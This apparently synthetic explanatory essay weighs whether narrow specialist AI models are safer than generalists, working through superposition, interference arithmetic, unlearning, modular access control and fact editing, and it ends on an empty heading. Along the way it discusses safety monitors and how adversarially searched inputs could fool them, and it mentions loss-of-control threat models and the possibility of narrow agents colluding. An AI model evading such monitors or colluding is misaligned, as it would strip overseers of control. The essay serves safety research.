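# Narrow specialist models versus generalists as a route to safer AI

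## The argument that narrower systems are safer

A narrow AI model, or specialist, does one job or works in one domain and can do little else. A generalist is a single model trained on broad data and used for many tasks. The large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents are generalists. The same model can write a sorting function and explain how a retrovirus copies itself. Some researchers think this breadth makes AI systems harder to keep safe, and would like more systems with limited jobs.

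There are two arguments that narrower systems are safer, and people often confuse them. The first is that, because of how neural networks store concepts, a network with fewer concepts should be easier to edit, monitor and control. The second is that nobody can misuse an ability that a model lacks, however the model stores concepts.

### How a network represents concepts

A neural network passes its input, such as a line of text, through a series of layers. Each layer represents the input as a list of numbers, called the layer's activity. The length of the list is the layer's width.

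On the usual account, a network is hard to read because its individual numbers do not each stand for one concept. Researchers instead model a feature, meaning a concept as the network represents it, as a direction in the space of possible activity. When the text concerns viruses, for example, many of the numbers shift together in a characteristic way. The idea that a network may also hold more features than it has dimensions is widely recognised, according to *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), an analysis of methods for finding and using features. A network can do this by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called superposition. The idea gained ground through *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic. That work used small artificial networks, with features the researchers knew in advance, and found that the networks represented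 several features in overlapping directions, as *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) recounts.

Overlap has a price, which is interference: the disturbance one feature causes in reading, writing or changing another. Suppose the direction for biological viruses overlaps a little with the direction for computer viruses. Turning one down then turns the other down slightly as well. (Task interference is something else, the loss of performance on one task that comes from also training on another.)

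A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept is monosemantic. Superposition is one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, mention another, which is that a network's design may not favor aligning its features with individual neurons.

Researchers have several tools for working with features. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept in a model's activity. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits the activity into many candidate features, only a few of which are active at once. Its middle layer is much wider than the layer under study, so it can separate features that overlap there. Steering means adding or removing a direction in the activity while the model runs, to change its behaviour. Ablation means switching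 off or deleting part of a network to see what is lost. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a probe's result is only a clue, and researchers need a causal test such as ablation or steering before claiming to have explained a mechanism.

Unlearning, finally, is training or editing a finished model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen ability. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to "selectively forget or suppress" knowledge. Suppressing differs from forgetting because someone may later bring a suppressed ability back.

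### What "narrow" can mean

Suppose a coding assistant can answer questions about how viruses infect cells because its developers trained it on general text, even though its users only ask it for programs. Making this assistant narrower could mean at least five things.

- Narrow training data. The developer trains a new model on code and technical documentation alone. Some virology may still get in, because public code includes software for analysing viral genomes.
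- Few abilities. The model fails when someone asks it about virology. Mini-Enedina, the example model in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is narrow in this sense. It handles one method of analysing beams in structural engineering, and when its makers asked about history or literature it repeated itself and gave no coherent answer.
- Few represented concepts. The network has fewer features inside it. This can come apart from having few abilities: a model that always declines to discuss virology may still represent a great deal of it.
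- Few parameters. The model is small. A small model can still have broad, shallow knowledge, virology included.
- Few permissions. The assistant may edit files in one folder and has no internet access. Everything it learned about viruses is still there.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. It accepts that a system with trillions of parameters may count as specialised if it offers few and well-specified services. This definition is sensible for a security engineer, who cares about what an attacker can reach. But restricting a generalist's interface does not change its internal features, so specialisation in this sense does not support safety arguments based on interference between features.

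*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also separates knowledge from permissions, listing narrowing a system's knowledge to one domain and reducing the scope of its actions as different measures. It adds a third measure, letting the system plan only over a short horizon, which has little to do with the other two. A coding assistant with no knowledge of virology and no internet access could still draw up a month-long plan for the code base it works on.

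### The argument from interference

In full, the argument needs five premises.

1. A narrower job needs fewer represented concepts.
2. A network that represents fewer concepts has less interference between them.
3. Less interference makes edits, monitors and steering more accurate.
4. More accurate edits, monitors and steering mean less harm.
5. Narrow systems, alone or combined, can do the work at acceptable cost.

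Developers of a coding assistant might install a probe to catch requests for malicious software. If the assistant is a generalist, the probe may also respond to biological viruses, because the directions that represent the two topics in the model overlap. The developers then have to choose between false alarms and a less sensitive probe. A narrow model that never learned any biology cannot confuse the two topics in this way.

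Premise 1 is less obvious than it looks, because a job's name is a poor guide to the concepts the job requires. For example, a programmer at a hospital laboratory will ask a coding assistant for software that tracks viral load, and the assistant has to understand what viral load is, so there may be no clean set of "coding concepts" to keep.

Premise 2 depends on the network's width. Fewer concepts leave more room for each only if the network stays about as wide as before, but people who want narrow models often want them smaller as well. Michaud and colleagues give efficiency as one of their two motives, and describe smaller networks that keep a generalist's coding knowledge without the rest. A network that shrinks along with its list of concepts may pack them just as tightly, so the efficiency motive conflicts with this particular safety motive.

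As for premise 3, interference is only one reason why these tools go wrong, and removing it will not fix failures that have other causes. For example, a probe can learn to detect a feature that merely accompanied the right one in its training examples. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev and more than 100 contributors, calls it unclear how well new methods for reading a model's internals can compete with simpler ones.

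Premise 4 links accuracy to harm, but harm also depends on how people use a system and respond to its output. A coding assistant limited to code can still write malware, and a monitor that detects the malware helps only if someone acts on the alert. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and emphasizes the incentives to adopt them. If so, preventing those incidents did not require more accurate tools.

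Premise 5 concerns capability cost, meaning the performance, training compute or serving cost that developers give up to make a system narrower or more modular. The best theoretical objection comes from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who themselves advocate specialisation. They raise Stein's paradox, a result in statistics. Suppose someone wants to estimate three or more separate quantities from noisy data. Under standard assumptions, a certain way of pooling the data gives a lower expected total squared error than estimating each quantity on its own, whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated. This seems to be a general reason to train on everything. They reply that the result ignores the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from, when some of it may be private or deliberately poisoned. A further limitation is that the guarantee covers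 only the total error. Pooling can make the estimate of one particular quantity worse, and a company that only wants a coding assistant cares about one quantity.

Developers may also be unable to train a strong specialist without first training it broadly. Michaud and colleagues construct an artificial task on which this breadth is needed. Combining several specialists introduces other failure modes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists cascading failures and weakest-link vulnerabilities among the problems of systems with many cooperating agents.

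Because the premises form a chain, the argument depends on the size of each effect as well as on whether each premise is true. A narrower job may need fewer concepts, fewer concepts may interfere less, and the remaining premises may also be true, but if each effect is very small, the resulting gain in safety will be negligible. The effects have to be measured, and most of the disagreement is about what the measurements show.

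### The argument from absent ability

The other argument is that a model can't use knowledge it doesn't have. If the coding assistant knows no virology, no prompt will get virology out of it and no flaw in its training will lead it to use virology. This is true however the network arranges its features. The argument therefore covers a specialist with tightly packed features, provided the dangerous ability is missing, but not a very wide generalist that has the ability, even if its features hardly interfere with each other.

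In *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, Stephen Casper (2023) argues that advanced language models in high-stakes settings should know what their intended application requires "and nothing more". The main attraction is protection against failures that nobody has foreseen. A developer can train a model to refuse only the requests the developer thought of, but a model that lacks an ability cannot use it in response to any request. Casper distinguishes a whitelist approach, which keeps only what the task needs, from a blacklist approach, which targets particular abilities for removal. Casper also denies that this is a disguised appeal for very narrow AI, since many useful systems need broad abilities. An image generator, for example, can draw nearly anything and still be unable to produce fake pornography of real people.

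Developers who have to justify a system's safety already use a similar distinction. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates the claim that a system could cause serious harm but operates under restrictions from the claim that it could not do so however anyone modifies or uses it. The second claim is much stronger, and it is easy to make without enough evidence. The paper gives training a model to refuse as an example of an intrinsic limit, whereas *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) groups refusal training with output filters, as methods that leave the underlying ability intact. The latter grouping seems right, so an assistant that refuses to discuss virology belongs with the restricted systems.

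The argument still assumes that the dangerous ability can be separated from useful ones, but Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons. It also assumes that the ability stays absent, but someone with access to the model's parameters might train it back in, or a user might supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. One of Casper's tests for a model without bioterrorism knowledge is whether it remains unhelpful when given the relevant research papers. The coding assistant would have trouble passing that test if its developers let it search the web, because its job includes reading and summarising technical text. Lacking virology knowledge also would not stop the assistant from helping with malware, which falls within its intended domain.

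### Who has argued for narrow systems

El-Mhamdi and colleagues make the broadest case, drawing on security, engineering, economics and sociology. On security, they argue that larger models are harder to protect. The leading defence of private training data adds a little noise to every parameter, so more parameters mean more noise. The leading defence against poisoned data removes outliers, but when a model has very many parameters, even legitimate data points lie far apart, which makes malicious ones hard to distinguish. They also argue that a model for many uses needs mixed data, usually from the web, in which sensitive or malicious material is harder to find. The points about parameters would apply equally to a very large specialist, so they support small models more than narrow ones.

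Their engineering argument is stronger. If a system consists of modules with clearly defined jobs, engineers can test each module separately and give it only the privileges it needs, so that a hacked or faulty module can do only limited damage. Their example is SHA-256, a function that computes a short fingerprint of a file. Cryptographers have studied it so thoroughly because it does only one thing. They concede that limited privileges are not enough if other parts of the system act on a module's output without enough checking. For example, a language model that can only draft emails can still spread a worm if the system sends the drafts unchecked.

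Michaud and colleagues briefly suggest that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous abilities and may be easier to understand mechanistically or to verify. They also suggest that acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so a world of narrow tools might carry less risk of humans losing control. They offer these as reasons for doing the research, but their experiments do not test them. In the experiments, skills are spread across many neurons, which makes it harder to cut a narrow network out of a broad one.

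Bengio and colleagues are concerned solely with loss of control. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the means to act, and goals of its own, and that removing any one of these would mitigate most such risks. Narrowing a system's knowledge is one way to limit its intelligence. They think narrow agents, such as driving systems, might operate safely if their abilities are limited enough, but they do not think narrowness eliminates the risk, and they warn that narrow systems could collude. They propose instead to build a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions on any subject, and they hope it would be harmless because it would have no goals.

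In a 2025 interview with Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of relying on large language models, cited AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, as a success for hybrid AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbolic methods. He also complained that investors would only fund language models. AlphaFold does show that a specialist system can lead its field, but Marcus's argument is mostly about where progress will come from rather than about safety.

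Other writers argue that narrow systems are easier to test. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that an agency can calculate a narrow system's accuracy because its task is defined in advance, while the open-ended output of a general system has no settled standard of correctness. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) argues that the field should move beyond narrow systems, but accepts that an auditor can characterise and certify how a well-tuned one behaves on inputs like those it was trained on. The limit to familiar inputs matters because accidents often begin with unexpected ones.

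These arguments for narrower systems depend little on interference between features. Michaud and colleagues come closest to invoking it, in their remark about mechanistic understanding. El-Mhamdi and colleagues, Bengio and colleagues, and Casper rely mainly on missing abilities, limited permissions and testable parts. Most of what these authors say would still hold if the five premises were false.

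### Four designs

Narrower systems have to improve on the safety of a single generalist model. A generalist has its knowledge of both programming and virology in one network, which can use all of it in responding to any input. Developers limit what the model does through training, monitoring and permissions.

A mixture of experts is also one network, but its layers contain many sub-networks, called experts. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a learned router activates only a few experts, which saves computation. The router learns whatever division of labour improves the model's predictions, and that need not match any human subject. Virology and programming may therefore not end up in separate experts, despite the hope, encouraged mostly by the name, that they will.

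Developers can divide a network's abilities themselves by training parts of it, called removable modules, to hold chosen abilities that they can later switch off. In the method of Roland and colleagues, a shared core is always active, and the label on each batch of training data, rather than a learned router, determines which module learns from it. One of their models has separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A company could offer programmers the core with the Lisp module and turn on the virology module only for a laboratory it trusts.

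The last design replaces the single network with several narrow models, each with its own training and permissions. They work together with ordinary software tools, and a coordinator divides the job among them, much as Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 under the name "comprehensive AI services". A coding model in such a system could send a question about viral genomes to a separate biology model and get back only the answer. But the coordinator has to interpret the request well enough to choose the right specialist, and if that takes a generalist, the system still has one at its centre, with access to all the specialists.

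## Interference between concepts and what it depends on

The argument from interference begins with two premises. Premise 1 is that a model with a narrower job needs to represent fewer concepts, and premise 2 is that a network that represents fewer concepts has less interference between them. Premise 2 is mostly geometric, so a calculation can check much of it. Premise 1 is about what networks learn, and there is less evidence on it.

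### The toy model

The usual starting point is the model in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A layer of width d has to hold n features, where n is larger than d. Feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is a list of d numbers, and a value fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent from the input. The layer's activity h is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value:

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ

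Equivalently, h = Wf, where the directions are the columns of the matrix W.

The simplest way to read feature i back is to take the inner product of h with wᵢ, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If every direction has length 1, the reading is fᵢ plus interference, which is the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)fⱼ over every other feature j. The inner product wᵢ·wⱼ measures how much two directions overlap. It is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical, and −1 if they are opposite. A feature whose value is zero adds nothing to the reading, however much its direction overlaps with wᵢ.

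Rarely active features can share a dimension because they are seldom active at the same time. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Each feature independently equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network stores them in opposite directions, so h = f₁ − f₂, and the decoder takes a positive number to mean the first feature and a negative number to mean the second. The decoder is wrong only when both features are active, because they cancel and it outputs zero for both. The expected squared error is 2p². If the network gave the whole dimension to one feature and always guessed zero for the other, the error would be p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is one-fiftieth as large.

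The decoder in this example has to be nonlinear, since it sets numbers of the wrong sign to zero. A linear decoder can explain at most half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are. Many probes are linear, so a low probe score doesn't show that a concept is missing from the network. If three features sit at 120 degrees to one another in a plane, a decoder can read any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. But when all three are equally active, they sum to zero, and no decoder can distinguish them from an empty input.

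During training, the toy network gives some features their own dimension, makes others share dimensions, and drops the rest, depending on how common and important they are. This is already a problem for premise 2, because the number of stored features isn't fixed in advance. If developers remove some concepts from the training data, the network may use the freed space for concepts it would otherwise have dropped. A coding model trained without biology might learn finer programming concepts and be just as crowded.

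### A worked example

Random directions are a useful baseline because they require no assumptions about what training does. The overlap between two random directions of length 1 averages zero and has variance 1/d, where d is the width. At a width of 4,096, a typical overlap is 1/64, or about 0.016. If k other features are active, each with value 1, some push the reading up and others push it down. Their variances add, so the noise in the reading is about √(k/d), which is 0.11 when d = 4,096 and k = 50.

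The total number of stored features, n, does not appear in this formula because inactive features add no noise. The noise is the same whether the layer stores ten thousand features or a million. When a programmer asks a coding assistant to sort a list, its virology features are inactive, so they don't interfere with a probe for malware. Removing them would reduce noise only on inputs that activate them, such as questions about viruses, which an assistant used only for programming rarely gets.

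Width does affect the noise, which rises to 0.31 if the developers shrink the layer to 512 dimensions. Suppose the probe raises an alarm whenever its reading exceeds 0.5. Noise alone sets off the alarm on about three in a million inputs at the larger width, but on more than 5% of inputs at the smaller one.

The number of stored features, n, affects monitoring in one way, which is that a monitor that scans every feature has more chances to raise a false alarm as n grows. At width 4,096, it would raise about three false alarms per input with a million features, compared with 0.03 with ten thousand. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 would reduce the larger network's rate to about that of the smaller one, but the monitor would then miss some weak signals.

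The largest overlap between any two features also depends on n, though only weakly. The number of pairs grows as n², while the chance that a given pair overlaps by more than t shrinks exponentially in dt², so the largest overlap is about √(4 ln(n)/d). Cutting n from a million to ten thousand lowers it from about 0.12 to 0.09.

A trained network may arrange its directions so that they overlap less than random ones would. The Welch bound limits this improvement. For n directions of length 1 in d dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least √((n−d)/(d(n−1))). All the overlaps can be zero only when n is no larger than d. A related bound requires the squared overlaps, summed over all ordered pairs, to total at least n(n−d)/d. In an arrangement that reaches this minimum, the noise from k randomly chosen active features with random signs is about √(k/d × (1 − d/n)). When n is much larger than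 d, the factor 1 − d/n is close to 1, so the noise is only slightly lower than in a random arrangement.

| Width d | Stored features n | Noise, random directions | Noise, best arrangement | Largest overlap, random directions | Welch bound on largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.016 |
| 4,096 | 10,000 | 0.11 | 0.085 | 0.09 | 0.012 |
| 4,096 | 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.047 | 0.09 | 0.007 |
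| 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 512 | 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.043 |

*Noise figures assume 50 other active features, each of size 1.*

Removing 99% of a million concepts reduces the noise by less than a quarter, even with the best possible arrangement. To halve the noise at this width, developers would have to cut the number of concepts to about 5,500. Having about a quarter as many features active at once would also halve it. Removing 99% of the concepts while also shrinking the width to 512 nearly triples the noise. Premise 2 can therefore be true while the effect is too small to matter, unless the network stays wide and the number of concepts falls close to its width.

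The same arithmetic applies to edits. Adding one unit of a feature's direction changes the reading of every other feature by the overlap between the two directions, typically 0.016 at width 4,096 and 0.044 at width 512. In a network with more features, an edit changes more readings, but it does not change any particular one by a larger amount.

Some evidence suggests that interference from overlapping concepts also raises the loss (the error that training minimises) in real networks. Shi and colleagues describe a geometric argument that, in one regime of the toy model, the loss should fall in proportion to 1/width, as the variance of random overlaps does. Fits to language models are consistent with this, but nobody has established that interference is the reason.

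### How many features a layer can hold

The √(k/d) formula describes an average, in which the disturbances partly cancel. In the worst case, they all add up in the same direction. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how wide a layer must be to rule out bad readings even in the worst case. They require one fixed set of linear probes to read every feature to within an error ε on every input with at most k active features.

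A layer can store n features and keep total interference below ε when k are active at once if its width is proportional to k² ln(n)/ε². The proof uses random directions in a layer wide enough that every overlap is below ε/k, so k overlaps cannot add up to more than ε. This width grows with the square of the number of active features but only with the logarithm of the number stored. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features relative to its width, provided few are active at once.

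Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions does much better, because the required width is at least of order (k²/log k) × log(n/k). If the layer is narrower than that, any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interfere noticeably. Some feature then has at least 2k others interfering with it, and at least k of those must push its reading the same way, so the guarantee fails for an input that activates those k. Adding a bias and an activation function to the probe doesn't reduce the required width much. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activity needs a width of only about k log(n/k), but it requires much more computation than a probe.

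To guarantee an error of at most 0.5 with a million features, 50 of them active, the random construction needs a width of about 550,000. Cutting the total to ten thousand features lowers this to about 370,000, while halving the number of active features instead lowers it to about 140,000. Models with a few thousand dimensions fall far short of these widths, so their developers have to rely on the worst combinations being rare, which is a poor assumption if somebody is searching for inputs that fool the monitor.

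Another of their results distinguishes reading a feature from editing it. Accurate probes require little overlap between the direction that reads one feature and the direction that writes another. Two features can be perfectly readable even if their writing directions are almost parallel, and their reading directions can be almost parallel too. So an accurate probe isn't necessarily suitable for steering, because pushing the activity along the probe's direction could change the readings of many other features. These nearly parallel directions can't occur if all the reading and writing directions have lengths close to 1, so how much this matters depends on the lengths in trained networks.

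These bounds concern storage, but a network also has to compute with its features. Shi and colleagues report a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on families of yes-or-no functions of sparse inputs. The number of these functions that a layer can compute grows at most roughly as the square of its width, even though the number of features it can store grows exponentially. On that scaling, a network with a hundredth as many functions to compute could be about a tenth as wide. This is probably the most favourable theory for premise 2, because it implies that the number of concepts matters a good deal. However, it is a limit on what is possible for a particular family of functions, and is weak evidence about how crowded a trained language model is.

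### Overlap between related concepts

Some overlap between features may be useful, although the calculations above treat it as an accident of packing. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. Interference is incidental when a network reuses the same dimensions for unrelated concepts that seldom occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra. It is structural when concepts share dimensions because they are related. For instance, a network might place the days of the week in a shared space so that their positions encode their order.

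Their illustration has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The overlap is −½ between any two hand gestures, −1 between heads and tails, and 0 between any gesture and either side of the coin. In a formula from the toy-model literature, the share of a dimension that feature i occupies is the fourth power of the length of wᵢ, divided by the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)² over all features j, including i. For rock this is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds, and for heads it is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The five shares add up to three, so the space is full. Deleting the coin features would free a whole dimension, but rock, paper and scissors would still interfere with each other as much as before.

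Narrowing a coding assistant could turn out much the same way. Removing virology gets rid of its incidental overlaps with programming, but these caused little interference because the two are rarely active together. Related programming concepts still overlap, such as malware and penetration testing (attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses), and these are the concepts a misuse monitor most needs to tell apart. Developers may not want to remove this overlap even if they could, since the model may be using it to represent what the two activities have in common.

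It is unclear how much of the overlap in a real language model is structural. Ivanov and colleagues can completely classify the geometry only in toy models. If most of the overlap were incidental, narrowing the model would remove more of it, but mostly between concepts that seldom interfere with each other.

### How many features does one domain need?

The obvious test of premise 1 is to count the features in a specialist and a generalist of the same width. A protein language model, which learns from protein sequences instead of text, would be a good candidate for the specialist. Counting the features is difficult because a sparse autoencoder has a fixed number of slots for them, chosen by whoever trains it.

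In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 slots on two large embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. Their theory predicts that a bigger autoencoder recovers the common features first, then rarer and rarer ones. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with some 4,000 slots had a match in every larger size they tried. On three test hierarchies, including geography and species, recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest sizes. The features that a small autoencoder finds therefore seem mostly stable, but their number is not an estimate of how many features the model has. If one team reports a few thousand features in a protein model and another reports a hundred thousand in a chatbot, the difference might come entirely from the sizes of their autoencoders.

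In the same study, Peng and colleagues also trained autoencoders on five different collections of data, which gives some indirect evidence about narrow domains. Between 26% and 59% of features matched, depending on which two collections were compared. Different kinds of text therefore use partly different features, as premise 1 requires, but they also share many. The evidence is indirect because all the autoencoders used embeddings from the same broadly trained model. The percentages show how much the collections overlap in which of a generalist's features they use, and a specialist trained from scratch might learn a different set.

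A common core of this size would weaken the argument. Suppose, for illustration, that a generalist stores a million features and a specialist needs a quarter of them. At a width of 4,096, the specialist still has about sixty times as many features as dimensions, and its noise is less than 1% lower than the generalist's even under the best arrangement of features. To gain much, a specialist would have to use only a few thousand features and not fill its remaining dimensions with ever finer concepts.

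### Training for robustness

Developers can also make a network represent fewer features without narrowing its job, for example through adversarial training, which uses inputs deliberately altered to mislead the network. In 2025 Gorton and Lewis linked the success of such attacks to superposition and found that adversarial training reduces superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, looked for the mechanism in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Each feature was active on 10% to 22% of inputs. Networks trained on an equal mixture of clean and altered inputs dropped more features than networks trained normally.

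Elimadi then built data with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity, including two at which a normally trained network kept all 100. The set-up made this result likely. The strong features were thirty times as large as the weak ones, and the attack was a tenth the size of an average input. Because the strong features dominate that average, the attack was several times larger than any weak feature's value. Elimadi measured superposition as the total squared length of the feature directions per dimension, which tends to fall when a network drops features.

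If larger networks behave similarly, robustness training would reduce crowding by making the network represent fewer features. The network would become less capable wherever the dropped features were useful. The training would also select features by how easily an attacker can disturb them, which has no particular connection to whether they are dangerous, so a large and reliable signal for virology would remain.

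### Are neurons already readable?

We have assumed so far that networks pack unrelated concepts together. In late 2026, researchers at two companies questioned part of the evidence for this. The dispute is about neurons, the units inside each layer of a language model that switch on in response to some pattern and add a fixed vector to the model's shared activity.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best-known examples of superposition. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% or so had two related jobs, and the team did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of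 neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models. As the essay acknowledges, the 90% figure depends on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job, so it is best read as a rough indication.

Cammarata argues that a neuron that appears to mix concepts usually began by detecting one and then expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself". Cammarata also revisits InceptionV1, an older image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Improving the network's design, without changing its size or training data, made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but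 did not start combining unrelated concepts.

If language models also behave like this, the reasoning behind premise 2 is wrong. A crowded network would lose detail instead of mixing its concepts together, so a generalist would already be about as easy to interpret as a specialist. Narrowing might still help, but the benefit would come from room for finer distinctions, such as between malware and penetration testing, rather than from less interference.

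Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied another model, the mixture-of-experts Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activity of neurons in the experts, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage as opposed to random text. They also found that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

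In an Anthropic study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) interpreted neurons by what they output instead of what triggers them. They used the J-lens, a technique that reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*), and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its triggers, but in both cases it adds the name "John". Such cases probably explain part of the gap between the old results and the new ones.

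Replies to the Goodfire work have questioned how far it generalises. The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) points out in a LessWrong post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, that the results depend on the texts used, and asks for tests on nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. These requests are sensible because a safety monitor has to work on strange inputs as well as ordinary documents.

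inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In every family of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the total grew 36-fold. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorts tokens, although inneratom-ai had not yet checked this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

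Although the largest Gemma 3 needs more neurons than the smallest, the number needed per layer and per dimension falls slightly, from about 1.2 to 0.9. The smallest model has 18 layers of width 640, and the largest has 62 layers of width 5,376. In the worked example, noise depends on how many features are active. If active neurons are a fair stand-in for active features, the larger model is no more crowded than the smaller one, which is a point in favour of big generalists.

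The neuron results do not rule out overlap in the shared activity. Superposition is about the directions of features, and neurons can look mixed without it. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and others in which chance at the start of training produced mixed neurons even though every feature could have had its own dimension. Conversely, neurons that each respond to a single concept can write in overlapping directions. The largest Gemma 3 has about 1.3 million neurons writing into 5,376 dimensions, so most of their output directions cannot be perpendicular to one another. Some of that overlap will be between neurons that write nearly the same thing, but the rest can still disturb probes and edits. The neuron findings therefore weaken the claim that generalists are unreadable more than the claim that changing one concept in a generalist may affect others.

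## Editing facts and removing abilities in a trained model

Premise 3 is that edits, monitors and steering become more accurate when features interfere less. It is easiest to test for edits to single facts. The most widely studied editing methods treat part of a network as a simple memory, whose mathematics gives the disturbance each edit causes.

### How a fact edit works

Each layer of a typical language model contains a feed-forward block with two matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the layer's activity into a list of numbers called a key. The second, W, turns the key into another list, called a value, which the block adds to the model's activity. When a model processes "The president of the United States is", the key at "States" retrieves a stored value that helps later layers produce the president's name.

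ROME, an influential editing method from 2022, changes such a fact in four steps.

1. Find a layer whose output has a strong causal effect on the answer.
2. Record the key k₁ at the last token of the subject, here "States".
3. Search for a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer.
4. Change W so that Wk₁ = v₁, while disturbing other facts as little as possible.

The simplest version of step 4 makes the smallest possible change to W. Let u = v₁ − Wk₁, which is how far the edit has to move the stored value. If keys have length 1, the smallest change is to add the matrix uk₁ᵀ to W. The output for any other key k₂ then becomes

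Wk₂ + (k₁·k₂)u

The first term is the old value and the second is the disturbance, which is proportional to the overlap between the two keys.

Suppose a developer corrects one fact a coding assistant has stored about a software library, and the assistant has also stored a fact about a different library. If the overlap between the two facts' keys is 0, the second fact's value doesn't change. If the overlap is 0.1, the second value moves a tenth as far as the first. The assistant will probably still answer correctly about the second library, since most of the old value is intact.

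The disturbances to unedited facts add up over many edits. Suppose each of a thousand edits moves its own value by one unit, and every edited key overlaps by 0.1 with the key of one unedited fact. If the edits push in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the unedited fact's value moves by about 0.1 × √1000, or 3.2 units. If they all push the same way, it moves by 100 units. The fact is probably lost in both cases.

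| Overlap with each edited key | After 1 edit | After 1,000 edits in unrelated directions | After 1,000 edits in the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/64 (typical of random keys with 4,096 entries) | 0.016 | 0.49 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 100 |

*Movement of an unedited fact's value, in units of the change that one edit makes to its own fact. The last column assumes that all the overlaps have the same sign.*

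As with stored features, the total number of facts does not affect these figures. Deleting the assistant's virology knowledge would therefore protect the remaining facts only if their keys also moved further apart.

Some overlap is useful, though, because an edit should also change the answers to rephrased questions. In this account, it can do so only if their keys overlap with the edited key. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) starts from the typical overlap of 1/√d in d dimensions and argues that no edit can be both perfectly local and perfectly general.

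### Overlap in real language models

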